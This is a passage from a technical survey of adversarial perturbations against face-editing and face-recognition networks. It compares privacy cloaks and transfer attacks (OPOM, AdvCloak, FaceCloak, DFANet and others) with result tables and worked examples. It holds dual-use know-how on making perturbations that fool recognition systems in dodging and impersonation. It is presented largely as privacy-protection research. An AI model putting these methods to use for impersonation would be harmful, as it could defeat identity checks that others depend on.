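| AGGAN | 100%, 0.202 | 100%, 0.368 | 0%, 0.000 |
| AttGAN | 8.55%, 0.027 | 25.51%, 0.037 | 49.51%, 0.062 |
| All three | 100%, 0.457 | 99.21%, 0.107 | 20.20%, 0.037 |

Joint training reduced the distortion on every editor, by 56% on StarGAN, 71% on AGGAN and 40% on AttGAN, compared with a watermark computed on that editor alone. Success rates on StarGAN and AGGAN hardly changed because their distortion had started far above the threshold. AttGAN had no such margin, so its success rate fell from 49.51% to 20.20%, by far the largest drop, even though its distortion fell the least.

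In this version, the joint watermark barely improved on the one computed on AGGAN alone, which already protected every photograph from StarGAN and AGGAN. Adding the other two editors brought only partial protection from AttGAN. The AGGAN watermark's success on StarGAN is true cross-model transfer, but the two editors are closely related. The watermarks computed on StarGAN alone and AGGAN alone had no measurable effect on AttGAN.

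### Fusion and tuned steps, together and apart

The later version adds HiSD, tuned step sizes and the masked measure of success. The ablation on CelebA tests the fusion rule and the tuned step sizes separately and together. The baseline is PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard iterative attack that Huang and colleagues adapted to produce a universal perturbation.

| Editor | Baseline PGD | Fusion only | Tuned steps only | Both |
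|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 84.5% | 27% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| AGGAN | 99.7% | 92% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| AttGAN | 1.5% | 82.5% | 20.4% | 87.1% |
| HiSD | 0.1% | 0% | 5.0% | 99.9% |
| Average | 46.5% | 50.4% | 56.1% | 96.7% |

Fusion alone mostly shifted success between editors. It gained 81 points on AttGAN and lost 57.5 on StarGAN, and the average over the four editors rose by only about 4. Tuning the step sizes alone helped on every editor but left AttGAN at 20.4% and HiSD at 5.0%. Combining the two brought HiSD to 99.9%, up from 0% with fusion alone. This fits the algorithm, in which mixing gives every editor a share of the watermark and the step sizes determine whether that share is large enough.

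The paper always lists HiSD last. If the algorithm used the editors in that order, HiSD had the last mix in every batch and still failed completely with fusion alone, so a late place in the sequence did not guarantee success. HiSD's natural step size may have been very different from that of the other three editors.

AttGAN's rise from 20.20% in the earlier version to 87.08% in the later one is harder to explain. Fusion without tuned steps already reached 82.5% in the later version's ablation, so tuning can explain only a small part of the rise. The masked measure probably explains some of the rest, since it ignores the unedited areas that lower the average.

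The ablation counts both averaging over faces and mixing over models as fusion, so it can't separate the effect of the batch average from that of the decay factor α. The earlier version does test α on its three editors, with curves of distortion, success rate and image quality as α changes, and reports that the method's settings greatly influence the watermark. These curves are the direct evidence on fusion decay, and they cover only face editors.

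Huang and colleagues also adapted several other single-model attacks to the universal setting. The momentum method had a success rate of 100% on StarGAN and 99.94% on AGGAN, but only 2% on AttGAN and 4.38% on HiSD. The plain iterative method had the highest rate of these adapted attacks on AttGAN, at 21.26%, but reached 0.28% on HiSD. Huang and colleagues conclude that these attacks over-optimise for one or two editors. The results table also lists the quality of the edited pictures, but three of the adapted attacks have identical quality values to four decimals on all four editors, despite very different success rates. At least some of those values are probably misprints, so the success rates are the safer comparison.

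Replacing PGD with the momentum method in the full algorithm made little difference. Success on AttGAN fell from 87.1% to 82.0%, while success on the other three editors stayed at 99.9% or higher. The fusion rule and the step sizes mattered far more than the choice between these two base attacks.

### TAFIM: learning the weights pixel by pixel

The fusion decay gives a model the same weight at every pixel and in every photograph. *TAFIM* (Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner, 2021), which aims to fool several face editors at once, uses neural networks to learn these weights instead. It also sets a stricter goal than distortion. Each editor should output a picture in a single colour that identifies the editor used: white for pSp, which reconstructs faces and mixes their styles, blue for the face-swapping network SimSwap, and red for StyleCLIP, which edits faces according to a text description.

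For each editor, Aneja and colleagues first train one global pattern for all faces and a network that generates a perturbation for each photograph from that pattern and the photograph itself. The final perturbation is therefore specific to the photograph, like those of ReFace, although a shared pattern helps to produce it. Fusing the editors' perturbations then takes three steps:

1. An attention network gives the perturbation for each editor a score at every pixel.
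2. A softmax turns the scores at each pixel into weights, and the method adds up the perturbations with these weights.
3. A second network, FusionNet, refines the sum into the final perturbation.

The training loss adds the errors on all the editors to a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The method fuses all the perturbations at once, so the editors have no order and no decay factor discounts earlier perturbations.

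In the four-pixel example, weights that vary by pixel can remove the loss that remains with a single weight per model. The fusion can follow A on the first pixel and B on the last, which gives the best shared perturbation, (1, 1, 1, −1). Softmax weights never reach 1, but scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so a pixel value of 0.76 where the signs disagree. FusionNet can then strengthen that value. The networks learn which pixels matter to each editor from the effect on the editors, and a sign average discards this information.

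Aneja and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. In one, they trained a single generator directly on all three editors, without the separately trained perturbations. In the other, they passed those perturbations straight to FusionNet without attention weights. Both did worse than the full method. The full method's perturbation was about as effective on each editor as one made for that editor alone, and adding editors one at a time did not significantly weaken it. The researchers report these comparisons as graphs of output error at different perturbation strengths, which can't be converted into success rates like those of CMUA-Watermark.

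The comparison without attention is the closest one to a test of fusion rules, because both versions start from the same perturbations. It supports learned weights over direct fusion by a network, but it did not test a fixed average or a decay rule. Aneja and colleagues also compared their method with CMUA-Watermark, using both its published pattern and a version adapted to their task, and CMUA-Watermark did worse on pSp. That test used a single editor, a prescribed white output and a competing method that generates a new perturbation for every photograph. These conditions put a fixed pattern designed to cause any kind of distortion at a disadvantage, for reasons unrelated to how CMUA-Watermark combines models.

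Generating a perturbation for one photograph took about 11 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 17.5 seconds for an iterative attack. A finished universal watermark only has to be added to the photograph, so learned fusion takes somewhat more computation per photograph but is more flexible. Learned fusion also had some effect on editors not used in training. Perturbations trained against pSp disrupted SAM, which changes a person's apparent age, and Style-NADA, which restyles pictures. Both tools use pSp to encode the photograph, so this result doesn't show that the perturbations transfer to unrelated networks.

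### The missing tests on recognition models

Researchers have continued to compare shared perturbations for face editing, for instance in the peer-reviewed *A Comparative Study of Cross-Model Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Face Forgery*. For face recognition models, there seem to be no published tests of fusion decay or of the order in which the models contribute. The joint attacks on recognition models by Tang, Zolfi, Hussain and their colleagues add losses or gradients from all the surrogates at the same image, so they have no decay or order to test.

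A test on recognition models could reverse the order of the models at a low and a high α while keeping the faces, the budget and the step sizes fixed. If the perturbations are effectively independent and the run is short, reversing the order should help the model that moves to the end at α = 0.5 and the model that moves to the front at α = 0.9. If instead each perturbation contains the running one, W starts at zero, and few pixels reach the limit, then the order should matter much less at either value. The test would have to measure match rates on models both in and outside the sequence.

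## Cloaks that cover all photographs of one person

A person who wants to stay out of face search only needs a perturbation that works on their own face. *OPOM* ("one person one mask"; Zhong and Deng, 2022) introduced such person-specific cloaks. An algorithm computes one perturbation from up to ten photographs of the user, who then adds it to every later photograph before posting it. The goal is dodging. The cloak has to work on photographs that don't exist yet and on recognition models that the user cannot inspect, so it must transfer across both images and models.

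### Why one identity should cause less interference

A simplified model shows how a shared identity helps. Suppose that small pixel changes shift the embedding in the same way on every photograph:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Dδ.

The matrix D records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. Dodging lowers the similarity to a reference embedding c of the same person, so the first-order gain from a perturbation δ is −c·Dδ, and the gradient depends only on D and c. Photographs of one person have similar reference embeddings, so their gradients nearly agree and interfere little with one another. Two strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, so a change that lowers the similarity to one reference may not lower the similarity to the other.

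In a real network, D varies with pose, lighting and anything that covers part of the face, and this source of conflict remains even when all the photographs show the same person. In the VGG-Face experiments on impersonation, a perturbation for three photographs of one attacker needed more than four times as much noise as a perturbation for one photograph. Zhong and Deng likewise found that their cloaks tended to fail on photographs whose pose, lighting or occlusion differed clearly from those used to compute the cloak.

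### OPOM: moving away from a set of embeddings

The simplest way to compute a person-specific cloak, which Zhong and Deng call FI-UAP, is to push each photograph away from its own starting point. For photographs x₁ to xₙ it maximises

Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + δ)‖, with δ within the budget.

But a perturbed photograph can move far from its own original and end up next to another photograph of the same person, which it would then match. OPOM therefore maximises the distance from each perturbed photograph to a set H that represents the person:

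Σ dist(f(xᵢ + δ), H).

Here dist is the shortest distance from a point to the set. Zhong and Deng tried three versions of H:

- The class centre is the average of the person's embeddings.
- The affine hull contains every combination α₁f(x₁) + … + αₙf(xₙ) whose weights sum to 1. Individual weights can be negative or larger than 1.
- The convex hull contains the same combinations, but with every weight between 0 and 1.

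With two photographs, the class centre is the midpoint between their embeddings, the affine hull is the line through them, and the convex hull is the segment between them.

A two-dimensional example shows how the choice matters. It ignores the rule that embeddings have length one. Suppose the two photographs have embeddings (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the attack moves the second embedding to either (−1, 0.5) or (3, 0.5).

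| Distance from the perturbed embedding to | At (−1, 0.5) | At (3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| its own original | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| the class centre | 1.12 | 3.04 |
| the affine hull | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the convex hull | 0.50 | 2.06 |

At (−1, 0.5), the perturbed photograph is only 0.5 from the person's other photograph, so the cloak has probably failed. At (3, 0.5), it is at least 2.06 from both. FI-UAP and the affine hull rate the two positions as equally good, while the class centre and the convex hull rate the second higher. The affine hull fails here because its line extends infinitely beyond the photographs, into regions where there may be no pictures of this person.

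The algorithm starts from a random perturbation and takes 16 steps:

1. For each perturbed photograph, find the nearest point of H. The affine hull has a formula for this, while the convex hull requires solving a small least-squares problem.
2. Compute the gradient of the summed distances to these points.
3. Move every pixel value by one level along the sign of the gradient, and clip to ε = 8.

The calculation does not use new photographs, so the method relies on their embeddings lying in or near the hull, and on the cloak shifting them in much the same way as the others.

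### What the protection rate measures

Zhong and Deng tested the cloaks by identification, in which a system searches a gallery of stored faces for the one closest to a new photograph, called the probe. Their Privacy-Commons dataset has 500 ordinary people, with ten photographs each for computing the cloak and five for testing. Each of the 10,000 searches used a cloaked test photograph as the probe and a gallery with one clean photograph of the same person and 10,000 distractor images of other people. The top-1 protection rate is the share of searches in which the closest gallery face belongs to someone else. A second dataset, Privacy-Celebrities, has 500 celebrities and 13,233 distractors.

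This measure has no match threshold. A larger gallery raises the protection rate, because it contains more strangers who might be ranked first. The rates are therefore not comparable with dodging rates from tests that apply a threshold to pairs of photographs.

The surrogates were three versions of a 50-layer ResNet trained with different losses. The six target models were different networks, three of which differed in training loss (ArcFace, CosFace and SFace) and three in architecture (MobileNet, SENet and Inception-ResNet). The table gives top-1 protection with the ArcFace surrogate, averaged over the six targets. The first row is FI-UAP computed on everyone's training photographs at once, which produces one universal perturbation.

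| Method | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| FI-UAP, one perturbation for everyone | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| FI-UAP, one per person | 71.1% | 51.3% |
| OPOM, affine hull | 72.3% | 54.6% |
| OPOM, class centre | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| OPOM, convex hull | 76.5% | 59.2% |

With the same attack and budget, giving each person their own cloak added 25 percentage points for ordinary people but only one for celebrities. For celebrities on the MobileNet target, the perturbation shared by everyone even beat the convex-hull cloak, by 58.8% to 57.5%. A likely reason is that the shared perturbation drew on up to 5,000 photographs and each personal cloak on at most ten, so optimizing a personal cloak involved fewer conflicts but also much less varied data.

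Most of the convex hull's improvement over FI-UAP comes from using the person's other photographs, rather than from the shape of the hull. Zhong and Deng also tried a version of FI-UAP that compares each perturbed photograph with all of the person's originals. It averaged 75.8% on ordinary people, 4.7 points above FI-UAP, while the convex hull gained 5.4 points.

They also computed cloaks for two actors from photographs found on the web and added them to frames of the television series *Sherlock*. The similarity between the frames and the actors' average embeddings fell as they used more photographs, and 15 photographs were enough for good protection.

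### AdvCloak: a network that learns to average

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, replaced the 16 steps with a neural network that generates the cloak directly. They trained it in two stages on photographs of other people. In the first stage, the network learned to produce a separate perturbation for each of 50,000 photographs. In the second, it worked with 3,000 people and 16 photographs of each. For each person it computed

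δ = (G(x₁) + … + G(xₙ))/n,

where G(xᵢ) is the network's output for photograph i. The training then added this average to all of the person's photographs and pushed their embeddings away from the originals or from a hull. A second network tried to tell cloaked photographs from clean ones, which gave the first a reason to keep the cloak inconspicuous.

Averaging finished perturbations usually weakens them. AdvCloak trains its network on how well the averaged perturbation works, so the network can learn outputs that reinforce each other. A simpler baseline averages perturbations from a network trained only on single photographs. With the ArcFace surrogate, this baseline protected 73.3% of ordinary people's photographs, compared with 78.4% for AdvCloak and 79.8% for AdvCloak with a convex hull.

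Liu and colleagues scaled every cloak to a Euclidean length of 1,200 before comparing methods. For a colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels, a cloak that changes every colour value by 8 levels has a length of about 1,552, so this scaling would shrink OPOM's cloaks by up to 23%. OPOM with a convex hull scored 71.3% with this scaling, compared with 76.5% in its own paper.

The advantage of AdvCloak came mainly from targets with other architectures. When both methods used convex hulls, OPOM did slightly better than AdvCloak on the ArcFace target (83.0% to 81.1%) but much worse on Inception-ResNet (56.8% to 79.0%). AdvCloak is also faster, taking 0.05 seconds per cloak compared with 2.81 for OPOM.

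The same study's results give an estimate of how much protection is lost when a person's photographs share one perturbation. FI-UAP protected 65.9% of photographs, compared with 89.2% for the attack it extends, which computes a new perturbation for each photograph. The 23-point difference reflects both interference between the person's photographs and weaker protection on new ones, since the original attack had access to every photograph it was tested on.

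### Information lost by taking the sign too often

At each step, OPOM adds up the gradients from all the photographs before taking the sign, so their magnitudes still affect the result. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Enhancing Generalization of Invisible Facial Privacy Cloak via Gradient Accumulation* that this has a different drawback. Research on training neural networks suggests that large batches lead to sharp optima, which are narrow peaks of the objective. A slightly different photograph or model would then lower the attack's success considerably. Small batches give noisier gradients, which can move the search from a sharp peak to a broader one.

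But a small batch also means taking the gradient's sign more often. Liu and colleagues point out that a small gradient entry at one step can then cancel a large entry of the opposite sign at another step, much as in the four-pixel example.

Over a longer sequence, taking the sign at every step can even move a pixel in the opposite direction from adding the gradients first. Suppose an attack uses six photographs in sequence, with a step size of 1 and the gradients below at one pixel. One rule takes the sign of each photograph's gradient, while the other adds three gradients at a time and takes the sign of each sum.

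| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Pixel change so far, sign every time | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Pixel change so far, sign after three | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The six gradients add up to +1.4. If they stay constant, the first rule lowers the total objective by 2.8 and the second raises it by 2.8.

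The 2024 method, gradient accumulation, combines small batches with infrequent signs. Each update of the cloak works as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of the current cloak.
2. Pick one of the person's photographs at random, add the copy to it, and compute the gradient.
3. Add this gradient, without taking its sign, to a running total. Then move the copy by one level along the gradient's sign.
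4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then discard the copy.
5. Move the real cloak by one level along the sign of the total.

The copy must move for the method to differ much from OPOM. If it stayed still, the total would be roughly a multiple of the gradient that OPOM computes from all the photographs, and the two methods would take nearly the same step. Because the copy moves, the gradients come from many points around the current cloak. A pixel whose gradient changes sign often across these points contributes little to the total, which should favour broad peaks over sharp ones. Each sign operation still discards information when the copy is updated, but this only affects where the method measures the next gradient.

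Liu and colleagues tested on the same ordinary people as OPOM, with the same perturbation budget and target models. The table gives average top-1 protection with ArcFace as the surrogate. The methods in the last two rows also use momentum and a technique that randomly switches off parts of the surrogate.

| Base method | Without accumulation | With accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| FI-UAP | 71.1% | 81.5% |
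| OPOM, convex hull | 76.5% | 82.6% |
| FI-UAP with both additions | 82.1% | 90.6% |
| OPOM, convex hull, with both additions | 83.5% | 90.9% |

The convex hull helps much less when accumulation is used. It improves on FI-UAP by 5.4 points without accumulation, by 1.1 points with it, and by 0.3 points with both accumulation and the two additions. The search method seems to matter more than the way the person is represented. Momentum also adds gradients before taking the sign, yet accumulation still raised the rates by 7.4 to 8.5 points on top of the two additions.

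The method needs more computation than OPOM. Protection levelled off when each update used about four gradients per photograph, or 40 for ten photographs. Over 16 updates that makes 640 gradients, compared with 160 for OPOM. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods with equal numbers of gradients, and their graph shows that accumulation still did better.

The evidence for the two problems with batch size comes mostly from object classifiers. Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of universal perturbations found that successive gradients from small batches pointed in less similar directions. The fooling rate rose with batch size, then fell when the batches became too large. For faces, the 2024 paper reports that OPOM did poorly with small batches, but ten photographs are not a large batch for network training. The problem there may be the lack of random variation in the search rather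 than the use of too many photographs at once.

The 2023 method applies the same accumulation to ImageNet photographs. It draws small batches of 1, 2 or 10 images, depending on the network, from a larger batch of 250. With ε = 10, its perturbations fooled the networks they were computed on an average of 95.93% of the time, against 94.88% for the best earlier method. On ResNet-152, the rate rose from 91.52% to 94.04%. These figures measure transfer to new images on a known classifier, where earlier methods had left little room for improvement. The face study's larger gains are on unseen recognition models.

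### A cloak from a single photograph

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of photographs the user has to supply to one. Its method, FaceCloak, feeds the photograph's ArcFace embedding to an image generator, which produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different poses, expressions, lighting and clothing. FaceCloak then computes one perturbation over these pictures.

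It uses two gallery faces as anchors: G⁺, the face closest to the user's photograph, and G⁻, the one farthest away. For each synthetic picture sᵢ, it minimises the average of

‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁻)‖ − ‖f(sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁺)‖.

The attack pulls all the pictures towards one distant identity and pushes them away from a similar one. Sharing a target gives the pictures a common direction, which should further reduce interference. The attack takes ten steps of two levels each, using the sign of the gradient.

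Three further mechanisms control where the perturbation is strongest. The first raises the budget from the basic 8 levels to 32 for the eyes, nose and mouth. The second does the same for areas of fine detail, where noise is harder to see. The third learns a weight for every pixel during the attack.

The table shows the comparison for the ArcFace surrogate, as Yahn and colleagues printed it. The figures are top-1 protection rates on Privacy-Commons.

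| Target model | FI-UAP | OPOM, convex hull | AdvCloak | AdvCloak, convex hull | FaceCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 72.3% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| CosFace | 63.5% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| SFace | 70.3% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet | 73.9% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| SENet | 77.4% | 82.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 85.9% |
| Inception-ResNet | 52.4% | 58.7% | 77.4% | 79.0% | 96.9% |
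| Average | 68.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

The FI-UAP and OPOM columns contain an error. They match the results that Zhong and Deng published for their softmax surrogate, not for ArcFace. The correct ArcFace averages are 71.1% for FI-UAP and 76.5% for OPOM. FaceCloak still has the highest average, but its lead over OPOM shrinks from 11.2 points to 8.9.

The last target model may also differ between the studies. Yahn and colleagues call it Inception ResNet-50, and the earlier papers call it Inception-ResNet. FaceCloak's result on this model is far above its results on the others. Excluding this model reduces FaceCloak's lead over AdvCloak with a convex hull from 5.6 points to 3.2.

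The larger budget for the eyes, nose and mouth has an even bigger effect. Averaged over the three surrogates, FaceCloak protected 76.6% of photographs without its three mechanisms, 85.8% with the larger budget alone, and 86.8% with all three. The other methods did not have this larger budget. The gallery, however, was less favourable to FaceCloak. Yahn and colleagues put all of the person's other photographs into it at once, so the cloaked photograph had to avoid matching any of them, while the earlier studies added one at a time.

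The 76.6% is the better measure of how well synthetic pictures work. OPOM with a convex hull averages 74.8% over the same three surrogates using ten real photographs, so one photograph and a generator seem able to replace the ten. In a direct comparison, cloaks computed from eight synthetic pictures transferred to unseen models as well as cloaks computed from eight real ones, although the real ones did slightly better on the surrogate. In a separate test, average protection rose from 68.8% with two synthetic pictures to 75.0% with eight, then changed little with up to 64.

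Yahn and colleagues did not compare FaceCloak with gradient accumulation, which reached 82.6% using the ArcFace surrogate, ten real photographs and a budget of 8 levels throughout. They also use the same symbol for the gallery that supplies the anchors and the test gallery. If the two are the same, FaceCloak had access to the faces in the test gallery, which a real user would not have.

### What the recogniser already holds

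All these comparisons put the cloak on the probe and leave the gallery photographs clean. Zhong and Deng chose this arrangement because a service may have collected a person's photographs before they began using a cloak. It fails if the service later stores cloaked photographs under the right name. In the simplified model, the same cloak shifts two photographs x and y by the same amount, and the shift cancels:

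(f(x) + Dδ) − (f(y) + Dδ) = f(x) − f(y).

Two photographs with the same cloak stay as close together as they were without it. Real networks are not this regular, but Zhong and Deng measured nearly the same outcome. With the ArcFace surrogate and a convex hull, average protection fell from 76.5% when the gallery photographs were clean to 17.5% when they had the same cloak.

They then computed several cloaks for each person, with an objective that also pushed photographs with different cloaks apart. The table gives the average protection over the six target models.

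| Cloaks per person | Against clean gallery photographs | Against cloaked gallery photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 17.5% (same cloak) |
| 5 | 65.2% | 79.4% (different cloaks) |
| 10 | 54.4% | 78.0% (different cloaks) |

Each additional cloak for the same face makes the others weaker against clean photographs. A user with five cloaks also has to reuse one by the sixth photograph. The test does not include a gallery that combines clean photographs with all the earlier cloaked ones, though a service that keeps collecting photographs would eventually hold both.

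### When the recogniser changes its model

A service can also replace or retrain its model. *Fawkes* (2020), which describes a tool for cloaking photographs, argues that evasion methods need full access to the service's model and stop working once the service updates it. OPOM and its successors partly answer this, because their cloaks also work on models they were not computed on. But OPOM's convex-hull cloaks computed on the ArcFace surrogate protected 86.5% of photographs from the ArcFace target and only 63.2% from Inception-ResNet, so switching models could remove much of the protection.

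The Fawkes tool instead perturbs the photographs that a service collects for training, so that the model later fails on clean pictures of the same person. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. The recogniser compared embeddings of clean test photographs with embeddings of the collected photographs. They repeated the test 20 times, each time with all the collected photographs of a different person cloaked.

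They found two ways for a recogniser to overcome the cloaks. The first was to retrain the recognition model. They ran public photographs of other people through the cloaking tools, then trained the model to give the clean and cloaked versions similar embeddings. The retrained model identified the cloaked users with high accuracy, and a trained detector also picked out cloaked photographs almost perfectly. Retraining only required being able to use the tools, not knowing how they work.

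The second way to defeat cloaks was to wait for better models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a recognition model built on CLIP, an image network that OpenAI published the same month. Once a service has copied a photograph, the user can't change its cloak, so the cloak has to withstand every model the service adopts later.

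Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish this from evasion at the time of recognition, where the user has the advantage because the recogniser's model is fixed before the user acts. A person-specific cloak on a posted photograph has that advantage only until the service updates its model, because the service can keep the photograph and search with it again afterwards.

The experiments with OPOM, AdvCloak, gradient accumulation and FaceCloak all use fixed recognition models, so they don't measure how well the cloaks work after the models are retrained. AdvCloak may be especially vulnerable to retraining because its users download the generator. A service could download it too and produce as many pairs of clean and cloaked faces as it needs for training.

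## Making one surrogate model stand for many

OPOM's cloaks protected fewer photographs when the target model had a different architecture from the surrogate. Adding surrogates of other kinds improves transfer, but the attacker has to find or train each one. Several methods published since 2020 instead vary a single surrogate during the attack, so that the perturbation has to work on many related networks. These methods usually compute a new perturbation for each face, so their success rates measure transfer between models and don't show whether one pattern would work on many faces.

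### Features that other models ignore

Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, looked at which parts of a face matter to different recognition models. For one middle layer of each model, they took the gradient of the match similarity with respect to the feature map, the grid of intermediate values that the layer computes from an image. They called this gradient the model's attention. On the same photograph, different models' attention fell on different parts of the face. The paper shows this in example pictures but doesn't measure how much the models overlap.

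A perturbation fitted to one model mainly disrupts the features that model uses. A per-pixel budget also lets the attack change all the other pixels, but where the surrogate barely responds to a pixel, the gradient is close to zero and its sign is a poor guide to which change would disrupt another model.

Suppose a surrogate model compares two photographs and rates the evidence that they show the same person at 0.9 for the eyes and 0.6 for the mouth. Its match score is the larger of the two, while the target model uses only the mouth. A dodging attack without momentum takes ten steps, and each step lowers the evidence the surrogate is using by 0.05. The attack spends its first seven steps on the eyes. If the attacker hides the eyes from the surrogate at every second step, the attack lowers the evidence from the mouth from the start.

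| Attack | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Same surrogate at every step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eyes hidden at every second step | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The varied attack does worse on the surrogate but better on the target, and this depends on the surrogate being nonlinear. If the surrogate's score were the sum of the two pieces of evidence, every step would lower both, and hiding the eyes would only slow the attack down.

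### DFANet: a different network at every step

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Zhong and Deng applied it during the attack, to a surrogate that had already finished training. Each iteration of their method, DFANet ("dropout face attacking network"), works as follows:

1. For every convolutional layer, draw a random mask that sets each output value to zero with a small probability, the drop rate.
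2. Compute the embeddings of both photographs with the masked network.
3. Compute the gradient through the same masks and move each pixel by one level along its sign.
4. Clip to the budget, then draw new masks.

Each of the 1,500 iterations masks the surrogate differently, so the perturbation is optimised against 1,500 different networks with the same trained weights. The drop rate was 0.1 for the ResNet and SENet surrogates, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet. As Zhong and Deng increased the drop rate, attack success rose and then fell. At very low rates the masked networks are nearly identical, and at high rates they can no longer recognise faces, so their gradients become useless.

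The main tests used the 10,000 impersonation pairs from the label and embedding comparison, with ε = 10 and a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Zhong and Deng built three groups of four models. The models differed only in training data in one group, only in training loss in another, and only in architecture in the third. The four models in each group give twelve pairings of surrogate and target. Each cell below gives the average success rate over those pairings, first without dropout and then with it.

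| Base attack | Training data differ | Losses differ | Architectures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 27.8% / 63.5% | 24.2% / 64.4% | 18.9% / 48.1% |
| With momentum | 39.1% / 85.2% | 39.2% / 85.5% | 37.1% / 70.3% |
| With momentum and random image transformations | 78.7% / 88.3% | 85.6% / 90.7% | 81.9% / 88.5% |

The transformations in the last row shift, rotate and scale the photograph before each gradient is computed. Dropout added 29 to 46 points to the first two attacks but only 5 to 10 to the third, so dropout and the transformations seem to have much the same effect. When the architectures differed, momentum reached 81.9% with transformations and 70.3% with dropout, perhaps because dropout removes some of a ResNet's values but doesn't change its architecture. Even the strongest attack reached only 64.8% when transferred from MobileNet to Inception-ResNet.

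The plain iterative attack took about 13 steps, far fewer than DFANet, but the extra steps don't explain the difference between their results. In a separate test, taking more steps barely changed the success of the plain and momentum attacks. It made the attack with transformations more successful, and the gain was larger when dropout was added. With few steps, adding dropout to that attack lowered its success.

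Zhong and Deng also tracked the embedding distances of 100 pairs during the attack, on the surrogate and on three targets. Without randomness, the distance on the surrogate fell steadily. With dropout or transformations, it fluctuated and ended higher than it did without them, while the distance on the targets ended lower. When the attack combined dropout, transformations and momentum, the surrogate and the targets ended at almost the same distance. The eyes-and-mouth example has the same pattern, which one would expect if the plain attack overfits the surrogate.

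In one comparison, DFANet's individual perturbations reduced recognition on nine target models more than the universal perturbation GD-UAP did. GD-UAP disrupts features in many layers of a network at once. Zhong and Deng excluded pairs in which both photographs were perturbed, because a universal perturbation can make the two images more similar. Individual perturbations don't have this problem, so the comparison left out a further weakness of the universal attack.

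### The TALFW dataset

Zhong and Deng then used these attacks to build a public test set, TALFW (Transferable Adversarial Labeled Faces in the Wild). The standard test for the original dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, drawn from 7,701 photographs. They looked for a small set of photographs that covered as many pairs as possible, and altered 4,069. They computed each perturbation on the aligned face and mapped it back into the full photograph, so that recognition systems that align faces differently can also use the images.

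Five openly available models scored between 98.78% and 99.82% on the original pairs and between 50.77% and 71.47% on TALFW. Guessing would score 50%. The combined accuracy of four commercial services fell from 99.65% to 72.33%, although Zhong and Deng had no access to the services' models and used no feedback from them.

TALFW can't show how much of this is due to dropout, because its perturbations were computed on private models using a mixture of methods. It is also a fixed set of images, so a newer model that scores well on it has been shown to resist only these perturbations, and might still fail against ones computed on a surrogate more similar to that model.

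### Making the surrogate harder to fool

Dropout changes the surrogate at random. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, change it in the direction that most hinders the attack. For impersonation, let L be the squared distance between the embeddings of the perturbed photograph and the victim's photograph, which the attacker wants to reduce. If ω is a feature map of the surrogate, the method replaces it with

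ω + η·sign(∇L),

where the gradient is with respect to ω and η is a small step size. This is the gradient sign step again, applied to the features and with the opposite aim. The researchers call these changes beneficial perturbations, because they help the network resist the attack, and call the changed network a hard model. Its loss on the same image is higher than the original network's.

The feature changes last for one iteration. Computing them exactly would require an extra gradient calculation in each iteration, so the method reuses the feature gradients from the previous one. Reusing them raised memory use by less than 1%.

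Zhou, Ling and colleagues justify the method by analogy. Training on difficult photographs helps a network recognise new ones, so computing a perturbation on difficult networks should help it fool new networks. The first-order expansion gives a more direct reason. A sign step of size η raises the loss by about η times the sum of the absolute feature gradients, so the attack in effect minimises

L + η‖∇L‖₁.

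The second term is large when small changes in the features would undo the attack. Suppose one perturbation reaches a loss of 0.10 with feature gradients that sum to 5, and another reaches 0.20 with gradients that sum to 1. The ordinary attack selects the first. With η = 0.05, the totals are 0.35 and 0.25, so the new attack selects the second. Another model computes somewhat different features from the same face, and a perturbation that still works when the features change is more likely to work on that model too. The argument is only approximate, since two separately trained networks can differ by much more than a small step.

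The tests used 1,000 impersonation pairs from LFW and four models: FaceNet, MobileFace, and two residual networks called IR152 and IRSE50. Across the twelve surrogate-target pairings, the feature changes raised the plain iterative attack's average success from 21.5% to 33.3%. When the base attack already used momentum, transformations and dropout, the average rose only from 52.2% to 54.8%. The gains also depended heavily on the target. With MobileFace as the surrogate, the plain attack's success rose from 65.4% to 86.9% on IRSE50, but only from 6.7% to 11.6% on FaceNet.

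If η is too large, the changes destroy the features and transfer falls. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tried a negative η, which makes the surrogate easier to fool. This still improved transfer in some cases, though much less, so some of the benefit may come from varying the features, whatever the direction.

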